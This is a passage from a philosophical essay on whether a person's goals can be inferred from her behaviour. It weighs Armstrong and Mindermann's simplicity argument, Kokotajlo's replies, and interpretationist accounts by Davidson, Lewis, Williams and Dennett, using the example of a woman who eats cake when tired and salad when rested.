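For a whole person, the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity makes the claim precise. The complexity of two objects together equals the complexity of one plus the complexity of the other once the first is available, apart from a small logarithmic term. Any compatible pair determines π, so the length of the pair is roughly

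K(p, R) ≈ K(π) + K(p, R | π).

Every explanation has to account for π, so the first term is common to all of them. Only the second term counts against the intended decomposition. It measures the extra program length required to specify what the person wants and where she errs, given her complete behaviour. In the invented count, this is 100 bits.

#### Detail about errors

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with how much detail an account of human error needs. They discuss anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A decomposition has to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how it varies between buyers, since all of this affects how far each choice falls short of what the buyer wants. People recognise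 biases easily, which Armstrong and Mindermann think hides how complex the judgement is, much as social skills seem simple until someone tries to program them.

This shows that the intended decomposition is long, but not that it is longer than the policy π. The policy already includes the price each buyer would offer after seeing each number, but not the verdict that the effect of the digits is a mistake and the effect of the chocolate is not. A single short rule, such as that numbers unrelated to a product should not affect its price, might supply many such verdicts. The detail argument therefore has force only if the verdicts are too irregular for short rules to cover.

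#### Variation in human judgement

Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same conduct. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's preferences violate a standard axiom of decision theory. When the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. The order of survey questions can also affect what people report about their own values. If a judgement about someone's goals or rationality depends on who is judging and what they have just heard, it contains information about the judge that is not in the policy of the person they are judging.

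How much this counts against the intended decomposition is less clear. Suppose 2^80 decompositions, each 1,100 bits long, would each be acceptable to some sensible judge. Together they have the same prior probability as one pair of 1,020 bits. If the cake-eater wants salad in nearly all of them, an observer who cares only about that question can ignore their differences. The bits needed to specify one acceptable decomposition rather than another therefore don't count against the acceptable ones as a group. The simplicity prior still doesn't single out the acceptable decompositions, because each has a sign-flipped partner of about the same length, and the habit pair also has many variants. But disagreement among judges is weaker evidence against the intended decomposition than it first appears.

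One could also reply that a person's goal has a simple definition and that judges vary because they make mistakes about it. Armstrong and Mindermann leave little room for this reply, since they use "reasonable" to mean compatible with human judgements about rationality. Someone who thinks that a person's goal is a fact independent of those judgements can reject that definition, and may then expect the simplest full explanation of the person to contain their true goal.

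#### The failed search for a simple rule

Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer goals from behaviour. The most explicit proposal is revealed preference, a method from economics that assumes people are rational and infers their preferences from their choices. The method is short, but applied without exceptions it gives something very close to reading C, and Armstrong and Mindermann object that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal need not have wanted to fail. Other proposals, such as John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree, remain underdefined and disputed.

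The paper describes this failure as indicative, not as proof, which seems right. Kolmogorov complexity depends on how short a program is, and a short program can take centuries to find. Of the three supporting arguments, I find the one from variation in judgement the most persuasive, despite the problem of counting. Conjecture 9 seems more likely than not to be true for decompositions of behaviour alone.

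### What the reviewers questioned

The published paper offers a conjecture here because an attempt to prove a theorem ran into difficulties. An earlier version, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), introduced a function B that measures how far each of a person's actions falls short of the best immediate reward. B is 0 in every situation for the habit and greedy pairs, and always −1 for the anti-greedy pair. For a real person with biases and long-term plans, B should vary between situations in a complicated way.

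The theorem assumes a constant C large enough to cover each basic programming step. The three degenerate pairs are then each at most 4C bits longer than the policy. If describing the policy together with the intended decomposition's B takes at least 5C bits more than describing the policy alone, the intended decomposition must be longer than all three degenerate pairs.

One of the three reviewers of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS 2018, a major machine-learning conference, objected that it did not justify this assumption. The reviewer said that the number 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work, and that the condition might be very demanding without an upper limit on C. In the invented count, if C is 5 bits, the degenerate pairs take at most 1,020 bits and the policy and B together must exceed 1,025, which an intended decomposition of 1,100 bits could easily satisfy. If C were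 50 bits, the policy and B together would have to exceed 1,250 bits, and the theorem would not apply to a 1,100-bit decomposition.

The reviewer expected the central claim to hold anyway, and raised the paper's score after the authors explained why B should be complex even for someone who knows the policy. The same reviewer still saw little new in the no-free-lunch theorem, given the earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, and considered the failure of simplicity the paper's main contribution. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without any experiments on humans. That criticism applies to Conjecture 9 but not to Propositions 7 and 8, which hold whatever people are like.

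### Charging for computing time

The degenerate pairs may win only because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested this, arguing that a fully rational planner would be slow if all of a person's biases had become its goals. A speed prior penalises slow programs as well as long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures of this kind in an appendix. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself.

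Neither measure harms the habit pair. Its planner never consults its reward function, so it takes about as long to run as π does.

The greedy pair looks slow because the greedy planner has to evaluate every action to find the best one, and each evaluation of R_π runs the whole policy to see whether it would take that action. With 1,000 possible actions, the policy runs 1,000 times, which adds about 10 bits on the logarithmic measure. On the other measure, it adds almost a million if one run of the policy takes 1,000 steps.

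Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this extra computation by giving the planner the reward function's source code. The modified planner checks whether the code has the form "give 1 to whatever this policy does, and 0 to everything else". If so, it runs the enclosed policy once and takes the action it outputs. Otherwise it plans greedily. It always chooses the same actions as the greedy planner, but on R_π it is nearly as fast as π. A similar shortcut works for the anti-greedy pair. The paper states this result as Proposition 10 and only sketches the proof. Some readers may feel that the shortcut is a cheat, since it skips planning exactly where planning would be slow. Without it, a speed prior might eliminate C and E, but it would still leave D, according to which she wants nothing.

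Changing what has to be short does not help. One of Armstrong's readers remarked that an assistant needs only the goal, which might be simple even if the planner is complicated. But the simplest reward function is zero everywhere, so a prior on the goal alone selects the habit pair. A prior on the planner alone selects the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a mixture that meets this requirement. The cake-eater could act from habit when she is tired and want exactly what she does when she is rested, with the division between the two chosen to balance the lengths. They see no reason to think that a sensible decomposition would be shorter than this mixture.

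Real learning systems do not minimise Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. They use regularisation techniques, which penalise complicated models during training. In a note introducing Armstrong's essay, Rohin Shah observes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every form of regularisation. He still thinks it suggests that regularisation would be insufficient. The propositions are therefore a reason to doubt that training a world model for compactness will produce the right goal variable, but they do not establish which goal variable it will produce.

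## The view that the simplest full explanation contains the true goal

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate decompositions are nearly as short as any pair can be, but they only conjectured that the intended decomposition is longer. The simplicity view holds only if that conjecture is false. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, named the opposite possibility the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the intended decomposition is the shortest way to generate a person's policy. Kokotajlo argues that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper fails to refute it, though he suspects that it is false for other reasons.

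### If the shortest program contains the goal

Every degenerate pair has to include a program for the cake-eater's policy. The habit planner, for instance, needs code that outputs cake when she is tired, salad when she is rested, and something for every other situation in her life. If the hypothesis holds for her, the shortest such code runs the intended planner on the intended reward function. The habit planner would then contain her real goal, plus some extra code that repackages the result as a habit, so a search through programs in order of length would reach the intended pair first.

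The invented bit count then favours the intended pair instead. Her policy still takes 1,000 bits and each conversion still adds 20, so each degenerate pair takes 1,020 bits, while the intended pair now takes 1,000 instead of 1,100. The odds favour the intended pair over each degenerate pair by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one.

The sign-flipped decomposition is much closer in complexity to the intended pair. If flipping both signs adds 5 bits, the prior favours the intended pair by only 32 to 1 (2^5). An assistant that weighed just these two would be 97 per cent confident that she wants salad. Serving her ten salads would have an expected regret of about 0.3, which most people would accept, but observing her meals could never raise the assistant's confidence above 97 per cent.

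Armstrong objected that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a pair from its negative. Kokotajlo replied that the same objection would apply to every use of Occam's razor. Anyone can take a good theory and add one step that inverts part of it and another that inverts it back. Scientists ignore such theories because the extra steps make them longer.

His reply works if the flipped version consists of the original plus something extra, but not if the two versions are equally long, as with the short programs for readings A and B. Physics has ties of this kind too. Physicists could consistently reverse the sign of every electric charge in their equations without changing anything they care about. With goals, however, the choice matters, because an assistant that reverses the cake-eater's goal will cook the wrong dinner.

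### Two compressed files

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended decomposition must be more complex than the policy because it contains information that the policy lacks. Kokotajlo calls this inference a fallacy. Any particular way of generating a policy, including the shortest, contains information that the policy lacks. For example, an instruction to print a nine a million times contains a loop that the printed number lacks, yet the instruction is far shorter.

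Armstrong answered by comparing the decompositions to two files, each compressed as far as possible. One unpacks into a single picture, and the other unpacks into the same picture plus a second, detailed one. The file that holds both must be larger unless the second picture follows from the first. The shared picture stands for the person's policy, and the additional picture stands for a record of how far each of her actions falls short of what she wants. The intended decomposition yields both, while a degenerate pair yields the policy and only a trivial record of errors.

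Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove. If the shortest program for her policy already consists of her planner and her goal, that program needs almost no extra code to produce the record of her errors. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to derive the errors from the policy. He held that someone would have to demonstrate it, and that the failure to find one so far is evidence that none exists.

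He also offered a way to measure the disagreement. Let B be the shortest program that generates both the policy and the errors, and let n be the number of programs no longer than B that generate the policy. Picking B out of those programs takes about log₂ n bits, which is 20 bits for a million programs and 3 bits for eight. So if B is almost as short as the shortest program for the policy alone, very few extra bits are needed to specify her errors once her behaviour is known.

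The lack of a known method for getting from her policy to her goal is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than Armstrong suggests. If the hypothesis is true, such a method is short to describe. It consists of going through all programs in order of length and taking apart the shortest one that generates her policy. But nobody can carry it out, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. We would therefore expect to have found no usable method whether or not the hypothesis is true.

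### Laws and initial conditions

Kokotajlo mainly argues that the case against simplicity proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physics explains the history of the universe, E, by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This has the same form as p(R) = π, and it also has degenerate versions. In one, the universe begins as an empty void and the only law is that E happens, which corresponds to the cake-eater who wants nothing and acts by habit. In another, the initial conditions already contain all of E and the laws do nothing, which corresponds to the cake-eater whose goal is a copy of her behaviour. Both versions can use the shortest program for E, so each is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair of laws and initial conditions.

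The arguments for Conjecture 9 also apply to the laws of nature. The true laws and conditions are complicated, and they contain information that the history leaves out, such as what would have happened if things had started differently. Physicists have searched for centuries and still have no complete theory. If these arguments showed that we cannot use simplicity to find a person's goal, they would also show that we cannot use it to find the laws of nature. Kokotajlo expects that few philosophers of science would accept that conclusion on these grounds.

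Armstrong thinks the two cases differ in what the investigator wants. Physicists want to know what happens, or what would happen, and with unlimited data and computing power they could find out. Someone with the same resources who wanted to help the cake-eater would know her whole policy but would still have to decide what in it counts as a goal. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that fixed odds between two physical theories with identical predictions do no harm, because either theory works equally well. *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* similarly grants that most radical scepticism, such as Descartes's worry about a deceiving demon, does not matter in practice. It treats human preferences as an exception, because an AI system meant to serve people cannot ignore errors about what they want.

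Kokotajlo replied that physicists also need the right division between laws and initial conditions, because they ask about events that never took place. Suppose the initial conditions are empty and the laws list the history of the world. To work out what would have happened if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet, we would change the conditions and keep the laws. This would give the same history, so on this account posting the codes would have been harmless.

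One participant in the discussion suggested that a predictor could answer the question without any such division. It could take everything it had observed, add a record of someone posting the codes, and forecast what comes next. If that works for physics, it should also work for the cake-eater's behaviour. Her policy determines what she would eat if the kitchen ran out of salad, but not whether she would be better off.

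The comparison is also slightly uneven, because E is a single history while π is a complete rule. π is closer to a table of what follows from every possible state of the universe. Such a table would fix the laws, apart from different ways of writing them down, whereas a complete policy is compatible with every goal. The analogy therefore shows that extra information does not always mean extra length, but it gives no reason to expect that we can recover people's goals as we can recover laws.

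Another participant pointed out that a single history shows the same laws acting on an enormous number of different states, while a single person's policy shows one planner acting on one reward function, which the observer never sees. To learn how the planner works, the observer would need to see what it does with other goals.

### If people contain no reward function

The hypothesis also assumes that there is a goal for the shortest program to contain. One critic said it would be astonishing if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. If the critic is right, the shortest program for the cake-eater's policy might describe brain processes that do not separate into a planner and a goal. Any planner and reward function would then be a description that someone added afterwards.

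The same critic argued that if N decompositions have about the same length as the intended one, and nothing connects being right with being short, the chance that the intended one is the shortest is about 1/N. Kokotajlo answered that near rivals are often a better theory with a needless twist, and a search for the shortest program would never select the version with the twist. Even together, these rivals don't outweigh the original. For example, there are only 32 possible twists of 5 bits, and each makes the theory 32 times less probable. His answer doesn't cover rivals that are short but aren't twisted versions of a better theory. And if people contain no reward function, there is no special reason to think the intended decomposition is the original.

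Kokotajlo's own doubts are similar. He expects that a better science of the mind will explain behaviour with new concepts, and that the simplest generator of a person's behaviour will have many components. People would then have to debate which components an assistant should be faithful to and which it should improve on. If there were eight components, there would be 2^8, or 256, ways to sort them into goal and planner. Each way takes the same 8 bits to specify, so choosing the simplest wouldn't identify what the person wants, even if the generator described their mind perfectly.

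Kokotajlo also gives an example in which simplicity seems to find the right goal. A man gives a little money to the poor, gives it conspicuously and picks ineffective charities. Perhaps he wants to help the poor, and a separate failing explains each of these facts. Or perhaps he wants other people, and himself, to believe that he wants to help. Both explanations fit his behaviour, but the second is much simpler. Many people would conclude, by something like Occam's razor, that the man doesn't really care about the poor. Kokotajlo is careful not to claim too much for the example, since one case could refute the hypothesis but not establish it.

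Very short programs may also produce the right data by a strange route. Kokotajlo imagines a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve, simulate other universes, including ours, and write out a person's policy in flaming letters. The instruction to run that universe until the letters appear, and then copy them, could be shorter than any description of the person's mind. The shortest program would then bypass her planner and her goal, and the degenerate pairs would be built on that program. Kokotajlo takes this as a reason to penalise running time as well as length, since simulating the universe would take an immense amount of computation. A time penalty may well rule out this program, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it leaves the habit pair close to the minimum.

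### Fitting all the evidence

A later contribution to the exchange proposed widening what has to be explained. Armstrong and Mindermann require only that a pair fit one person's policy, but a world model also has to account for how brains work, how people evolved and what they say about their own goals. Under this proposal, simplicity would still fail for a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but for a mind that arose in our universe, even an alien one, facts about its origin would help to rule out the degenerate pairs. The proposal is closer to the simplicity view than the original hypothesis is, because that view concerns the shortest explanation of everything a world model could learn from.

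Armstrong replied that he was pursuing this approach himself, but that the evidence is not labelled as evidence about goals. A remark may be false, and someone still has to interpret the activity in a brain scan as wanting or as error.

Evolutionary history has the same limitation. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss research that treats apparent biases as sensible uses of limited computing power. A habit that looks irrational today might have been the best available one in the environments where people evolved, and an observer could use this to judge which planners to expect. They consider the idea extremely difficult to apply. It also assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

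### A thousand people and one planner

A world model has another advantage over an observer of one person because it describes many people at once. Suppose it has to account for 1,000 people, and the shortest separate description of each person's policy takes 1,000 bits. Listing all the policies takes 1,000,000 bits. Now suppose that people's minds work in much the same way, so that one 50,000-bit planner can produce each person's policy from a 200-bit goal. The total is then 50,000 + 1,000 × 200 = 250,000 bits.

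For one person, the shared planner would take 50,200 bits, against 1,000 for the alternative. It becomes the shorter option from the 63rd person onwards, and by the thousandth it saves 750,000 bits. This saving is missed if we consider only a single policy. With these numbers, the shortest program that generates everyone's behaviour does so using goals, much as the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis requires. This also partly answers the objection that an observer only sees a planner applied to one reward function, since here the same planner is applied to 1,000 of them.

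A shared planner can even change which goal we attribute to the man who gives to the poor. Suppose that, when we describe him on his own, the goal of helping takes 15 bits and his failings take 60, while the goal of seeming to help takes 25 bits and needs no failings. Simplicity then favours the cynical account, at 25 bits against 75, by 2^50 to 1. But if most people are careless about charities and like to be seen giving, the shared planner already includes those failings, and his own description needs only the goal. Simplicity then favours the kinder account, at 15 bits against 25, by about a thousand to one, provided that both accounts still fit what he does.

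The saving also applies to the degenerate pairs. A program can generate all 1,000 policies by the short route and then use one loop to relabel them all.

| Description of all 1,000 people | Invented length in bits |
|---|---|
| A separate policy for each person | 1,000,000 |
| One shared planner and a goal for each person | 250,000 |
| The same, with the planner and every goal flipped | 250,005 |
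| Everyone wants nothing and acts by habit | 250,020 |
| Everyone wants exactly what they do | 250,020 |
| Everyone wants the opposite of what they do | 250,020 |

If the intended account is the one at 250,000 bits, it is 20 bits shorter than each degenerate account and 5 bits shorter than the flipped account. These margins are the same as for the cake-eater alone, and adding another million people would not change them.

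Because people share a planner, a program does need extra bits to flip some of them and not others. To flip only the cake-eater, it has to identify her among 1,000 people, which takes about 10 bits, and then reverse her signs, which takes another 5. Flipping an arbitrary half of the population takes almost 1,000 bits. The directions of people's goals are therefore tied together. If someone could establish that the cake-eater wants salad, an account that flipped everyone except her would be 15 bits longer than one that flipped nobody, and so about 33,000 times less likely under the prior. A single normative assumption about one person could do much to determine the direction of everyone else's goals in such a model, but no amount of behaviour could replace that assumption.

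The calculation also assumes that the shared 50,000 bits are the planner and the 200 personal bits are the goal. Compression separates what people have in common from what varies between them. This division suits physics, where the laws are the same everywhere and the conditions differ. People, however, share many goals, such as avoiding pain, and differ in many of their weaknesses. If everyone gives in to cake when tired, the shared part will include that tendency whether it is a failing or a desire. The shared part could likewise contain a wish for admiration instead of a set of failings about charity, which would bring back the cynical account of the donor. The personal bits can also mix goals with weaknesses. The cake-eater's might record both her liking for salad and an unusually poor memory, and an assistant that treated all 200 as her goal would help her forget things.

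## The view that goals are fixed by the best interpretation

Compression alone cannot show which part of a description of people is the goal. Interpretationists think that other standards can show this, because they hold that an agent's goals are whatever the best overall interpretation ascribes to it. Their view therefore needs an account of what makes one interpretation better than another. Donald Davidson, David Lewis, Daniel Dennett and Robbie Williams all rely in some way on the assumption that agents are largely reasonable. That assumption can favour one interpretation of the cake-eater over another that predicts the same meals.

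### Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson's version began with language. Suppose a stranger shouts "Ionlay!" whenever a lion appears. He may mean that a lion is present, or he may mean that a goat is present and mistake every lion for a goat. His shout depends on both what he means and what he believes, just as a policy depends on both a planner and a reward function. In both cases, an observer sees only the combined result.

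Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which an interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence and correspondence, which are, roughly, whether a speaker's beliefs fit each other and whether they fit the world. Davidson also applied charity to goals. In a line that Lewis quotes, the interpreter tries to find the speaker consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", judged by the interpreter's own standards. An interpreter needs the assumption about the good to work out what the cake-eater wants.

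### Lewis's six constraints

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would respond to different circumstances. This is more than Karl's whole policy, since it includes the state of every particle in his brain. The task is to derive what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis is not asking how anyone could find this out in practice. He wants to know how the physical facts determine the others, and he proposes six principles that link them:

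- **Charity.** Karl believes and desires what he ought to, which in our opinion is roughly what we would believe and desire in his place. In a refined version, Karl and we share a method of learning from evidence and a set of basic values, so most differences between us come from different evidence. The match is only approximate, because upbringing also affects values. Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel.
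- **Rationalization.** Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Formally, his actual behaviour at any time has the highest expected utility of all the alternatives, or ties for it.
- **Truthfulness.** Karl takes part in a convention of speaking truly. He wants to shout "Ionlay!" only when a lion is present, and believes that others want the same.
- **Generativity.** A finite set of rules, preferably uniform and simple, gives Karl's sentences their meanings.
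- **Manifestation.** The sentences Karl is disposed to utter normally express things he believes. Lewis thought that there should be a companion principle for desires, but did not see how to state it.
- **Triangle.** Karl's beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis prefers to apply his principles in stages. He first uses Rationalization and Charity to work out Karl's beliefs and desires, treating Karl's speech as just more behaviour. He then uses Truthfulness and Generativity to work out what Karl's sentences mean, and Triangle to express Karl's attitudes in Karl's own words. Lewis thinks a method based on Davidson's, which starts from what Karl would say, relies too heavily on language. If the stages can't be separated, the imagined knower can try every complete interpretation and keep those that fit best.

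Lewis takes these principles from common sense and holds that they implicitly define belief, desire and meaning. So although they go beyond the behavioural data, he doesn't regard them as guesses about something hidden. A state counts as a desire because it belongs to a system that conforms to them, "for the most part, more or less". On this view, someone who rejected all the principles and still asked what Karl really wanted would no longer be asking about desire.

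### What the constraints do to the cake-eater

The constraints give the following results for the four readings of the woman who eats cake when tired and salad when rested.

| Principle | A: wants salad | B: wants cake | C: wants exactly what she does | D: wants nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | Fails when she is tired | Fails when she is rested | Satisfied | Satisfied formally, but she has no reason for any meal |
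| Charity | Satisfied if we would want salad in her place | Satisfied if we would want cake in her place | Fails over a whole life | Fails |
| Truthfulness, if she says she wants salad even when tired | Satisfied | Fails | Fails for tired evenings | Fails |
| Generativity, Manifestation and Triangle | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

Rationalization alone selects C, as revealed preference does. D passes the formal test only because every choice ties for best. It fails the informal requirement because nothing about her desires makes eating cake a good thing to do.

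Charity rules out D, since hardly anyone with values like ours wants nothing. It counts less against C if we consider only two foods, because many sensible people like comfort food when they are tired. But applied to her whole life, C implies that she wanted to forget her umbrella and to pay more for chocolate because of the digits in her social security number. No values we share with her would produce those desires.

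Choosing between A and B is harder. Rationalization counts frequent failure against an interpretation, so it favours A if she is rested more often than tired. If she is rested at seven meals in ten, she acts against her wishes at three meals in ten under A and at seven in ten under B. Rationalization also counts against flipping the sign of all her goals at once. If she gets what she wants in nine choices out of ten under the original decomposition, she acts against her goals in nine out of ten under the sign-flipped one. The simplicity prior couldn't separate these two decompositions.

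Counting failures would imply that a new mother who is tired at nine meals in ten wants cake, even if she resents every slice. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) suggests a reply. Lewis had come to see his original question as too individualistic, and thought the best interpretation of Karl was the one that worked best for Karl's kind as a whole. He compares people with a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state normally stores a number in register 17. That state still stores the number in a defective calculator where it no longer has its usual effects. Similarly, if a certain brain state is a desire for salad in people generally, it is a desire for salad in the exhausted mother, even though it rarely gets her to eat any. Lewis concedes that this makes her desires depend partly on other people, which is in some tension with the feeling that they are hers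 alone.

Truthfulness settles the matter more directly if she says that she wants salad, even on tired evenings. An interpreter could defend B by reading "want" as "want to avoid" in her lunchtime remarks, but Generativity counts against such an exception. Generativity would not rule out reversing the word throughout the language, since that would be uniform and almost as simple. Rationalization would rule it out, because most people would then spend their lives pursuing what they wanted to avoid.

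### Why coherence is too weak

Chalmers notes in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that the most familiar version of the view relies on means-end rationality, the principle that people do what serves their ends according to their beliefs. This principle is compatible with many interpretations of the same behaviour. Suppose the cake-eater looks at a slice of cake, picks it up and eats it. She may believe that it is cake and want to eat cake, or believe that it is a lump of mud and want to eat mud. Her action serves her desire equally well under both interpretations, and an interpreter can adjust her other beliefs and desires to match.

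In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2020) therefore requires more than coherence. He distinguishes structural rationality, which includes having consistent beliefs and acting in ways that suit one's ends, from substantive rationality, which is responsiveness to good reasons. The mud interpretation meets the structural standard but badly fails the substantive one, because she is looking at a cake in good light with no evidence of mud, and she has no good reason to want to eat mud.

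Williams's summary of the book (2021) explains how the theory arrives at this standard. Perceptions and intentions to move get their content from their functions, much as a thermostat's sensor represents room temperature because its function is to respond to it. This account fails for beliefs and desires, because Harry may want world peace and fail to bring it about without anything in his mind malfunctioning. For these states, which lie between perception and action, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most rational. Williams treats facts about justification as basic, alongside the physical facts, so he does not claim to derive goals from behaviour alone.

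Substantive rationality also helps an interpreter separate goals from beliefs. A tired diner might choose cake because she wants to sleep and thinks cake helps, or because she wants to stay awake and thinks cake prevents sleep. Suppose all she has read about this is a magazine article claiming that cake helps people sleep. Her evidence then supports the belief in the first interpretation but not the one in the second. An interpreter who knows what she has read, and what it gives her reason to believe, can prefer the first.

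#### Natural properties

Some incorrect interpretations are harder to exclude because their errors cancel out. Suppose an interpreter takes her concept of cake to stand for plates with cake on them, and her concept of sweetness to stand for having something sweet on top. As long as every cake has its own plate, her thought that the cake is sweet will be true in the same circumstances as under the correct interpretation.

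The usual remedy, which Lewis brought into the theory of interpretation in 1983, is to prefer interpretations that use natural properties, roughly those that mark real similarities between things. This preference is a philosopher's counterpart to a simplicity prior. Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of language, and the preference restricts that choice to languages whose basic words name natural properties. In his *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams derives the preference from rationality. He argues that unnatural properties have no role in genuine explanations, so an agent who used them to explain what she saw would be responding badly to her evidence.

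For the cake-eater, however, naturalness separates A from B no better than simplicity does, because cake is as natural a thing to want as salad. Choosing between the two readings requires a judgement about which food she has reason to want, and a preference for natural concepts does not provide that judgement.

### Dennett's real patterns

Taking Dennett's intentional stance means treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what is rational given them. The physical stance instead predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance from how a thing is supposed to work. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that the beliefs and desires are real in the sense that they belong to a real pattern in behaviour. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a verbatim record.

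He illustrates the test with an image of ten rows of ninety dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones. Sending the image dot by dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule takes far fewer, even if random noise has changed some dots and the sender must also list the exceptions. With enough noise, the rule and its exceptions take as many bits as the dot-by-dot version, and no usable pattern remains.

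The simplicity view favours the shortest description, whereas Dennett counts any description that saves space. Several patterns can therefore be real in the same data, and he accepts that this applies to people's beliefs and desires. In his example, two observers, Brown and Jones, interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and each predicts her behaviour well. Each dismisses his own mistakes as noise, and neither can improve his account by studying the other's successes. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett maintains that even if Brown is right, his may not be the better interpretation overall. On Dennett's view, no deeper fact need settle which account gives her real beliefs, and the choice between them is pragmatic.

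This indeterminacy differs from the one that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions, and they do equally well only because both tolerate noise. Dennett grants that a close enough look at Ella just before the event would have favoured Brown, though it would have meant leaving the intentional stance for a more laborious one. A powerful world model might be able to do that extra work. But readings A to D make the same predictions about every meal, so a closer look at behaviour would not separate them.

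Critics have found Dennett's test too permissive. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, calls the notion of a pattern too weak and indeterminate to support realism about the mind. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues that no available criterion picks out the patterns that correspond to structures in the world, so if any pattern is real, all are. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, in which a short program must compute the interpretation from the physical system. This would exclude interpretations with long lists of special cases, but it would not distinguish A from B, because a program that translated her brain states into "wants salad" would need only a small change to output "wants cake".

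### Armstrong's normative assumptions

Armstrong has described the split into planner and reward function as an intentional stance, and denied that it is a natural fact about the world. He says Dennett adopts the stance because it makes prediction easier, whereas he adopts it to extract people's preferences so that an AI system can satisfy them. An interpretation that predicts behaviour well may still get those preferences wrong.

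Armstrong thinks the missing piece is a normative assumption, one about what counts as a goal or an error, which observation cannot supply. An example is "She judges better when rested." Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often judge each other irrational and that these judgements often agree. Behaviour alone is compatible with every goal, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions. Armstrong thinks these judgements seem easy because of theory of mind, the ordinary human ability to read other people, which is hard to switch off.

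In his research agenda, Armstrong aims to synthesise a person's preferences into a single utility function, and he builds in assumptions of this kind from the start. When someone says she wants to exercise more, we observe only that she said it. To infer her preferences from the remark, we have to assume something about when people are sincere and which sincere remarks deserve weight. This resembles Lewis's principle of Truthfulness, but Lewis treats that principle as part of what desire and meaning are, whereas Armstrong treats such links as assumptions that someone has to add.

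The difference matters when people share an assumption that may be mistaken. Their agreement would show that they use the same standard, but not that the standard matches an independent fact about people's goals. An interpretationist can answer that there is no such fact. Armstrong can avoid the dispute, because a system that satisfied preferences as people generally understand them would already do most of what he wants.

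The choice of assumption also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her into situations where her behaviour serves her reward function very badly. Under A, an assistant would manipulate the diner by keeping her up late, but under B it would do so by making sure she slept well.

### Whose standard counts

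Under Charity, an interpreter judges by what "we" would want, but people want different things. An interpreter who cares about health chooses A, while one who thinks enjoying food matters more chooses B. Lewis anticipated the complaint that the standard is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a reasonable answer to someone who has to judge, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between two careful judges. His refined version of Charity reduces such disagreement, because an interpreter who dislikes salad can still recognise a concern for health that he shares, and see that it would lead someone with the diner's medical history to want salad.

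Williams avoids relying on opinion by appealing to facts about what is rational. If such facts exist, at least one of the two judges is wrong. But a system would still need to learn those facts, and its designers would probably have to begin with human opinion.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes a more sceptical view. It argues that whether a system has a goal depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments about what counts as an agent. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can count as pursuing that temperature, and a rock can count as wanting to roll downhill. An observer needs a further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless, and the paper calls the choice of principle arbitrary. Even the agent's boundary depends on the frame. If the diner's friend hides the cake every evening, the diner and her friend can be treated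 as one system that always eats salad.

Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument, and they leave a formal proof and the question of how to choose a frame to later work. They mention formalising Dennett's appeal to usefulness as predictive or explanatory power as one option. Predictive power could rule out the rock's supposed wants, which do not help predict its path, but it could not separate A to D. The word "arbitrary" also seems too strong. Abel and colleagues give good reasons to think that behaviour does not determine the frame, but Lewis would say that the ordinary meaning of "want" does.

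Another objection is that charity makes people too reliable. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues that if interpretation had to find most beliefs true, doubts about the external world could not arise, which he considers absurd. This counts against a version of charity that maximises truth, but has less force against Williams, who maximises rationality. Williams discusses a case in which Sally sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do so, when a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet on a whim. Her belief is false, but he holds that it is justified, so an interpreter can attribute it to her without making her unreasonable.

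### Minds unlike ours

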